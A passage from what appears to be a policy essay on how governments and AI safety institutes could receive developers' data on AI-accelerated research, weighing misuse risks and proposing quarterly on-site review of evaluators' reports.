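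A government could also compare figures from different developers. A rise at one company may reflect an unusual quarter, but similar rises at four companies would be hard to dismiss. Better estimates of r would also need such comparisons. If the figures became alarming, only governments could make every developer slow down together. If one company slowed down alone on its evaluators' advice, the main effect would be that a rival took the lead.

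The most serious objection is that governments have their own stake in faster AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military technology into a decisive one if AI progress suddenly accelerated, and that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. Officials with all the developers' acceleration data would know which company to favour, or to target in a dispute. This concern is strongest in the United States, where the center's instructions emphasise international competition and the administration has quarrelled publicly with a leading developer.

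Keeping the data from an institute would not keep them from the government, however, because officials have other ways to demand them. A government with no regular source would probably first ask for the figures during a crisis, when it would have no earlier quarters to compare them with. That seems worse for the public than giving the data to an imperfect custodian. It is less clearly worse for Larkmoor, which would be harmed by any leak from the institute and might never face a crisis.

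One arrangement can accommodate the better arguments on each side. The company keeps its raw figures on its own computers, where embedded evaluators check them against its logs. Every quarter, a named official from the institute visits to read the evaluators' full report, including anything the company redacted from the published version, and takes away only an agreed statement of the trend. The official can ask how the company counts its tasks but does not create a second copy of the chip-hour figures that could be stolen.

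Such visits would not need a new law if the company agreed to them. The British institute could arrange one under its existing research programme. The American center would find it harder to justify the time, because it has so few staff and its list of risks omits automated AI research. The Commerce Department could add it to the list without Congress.
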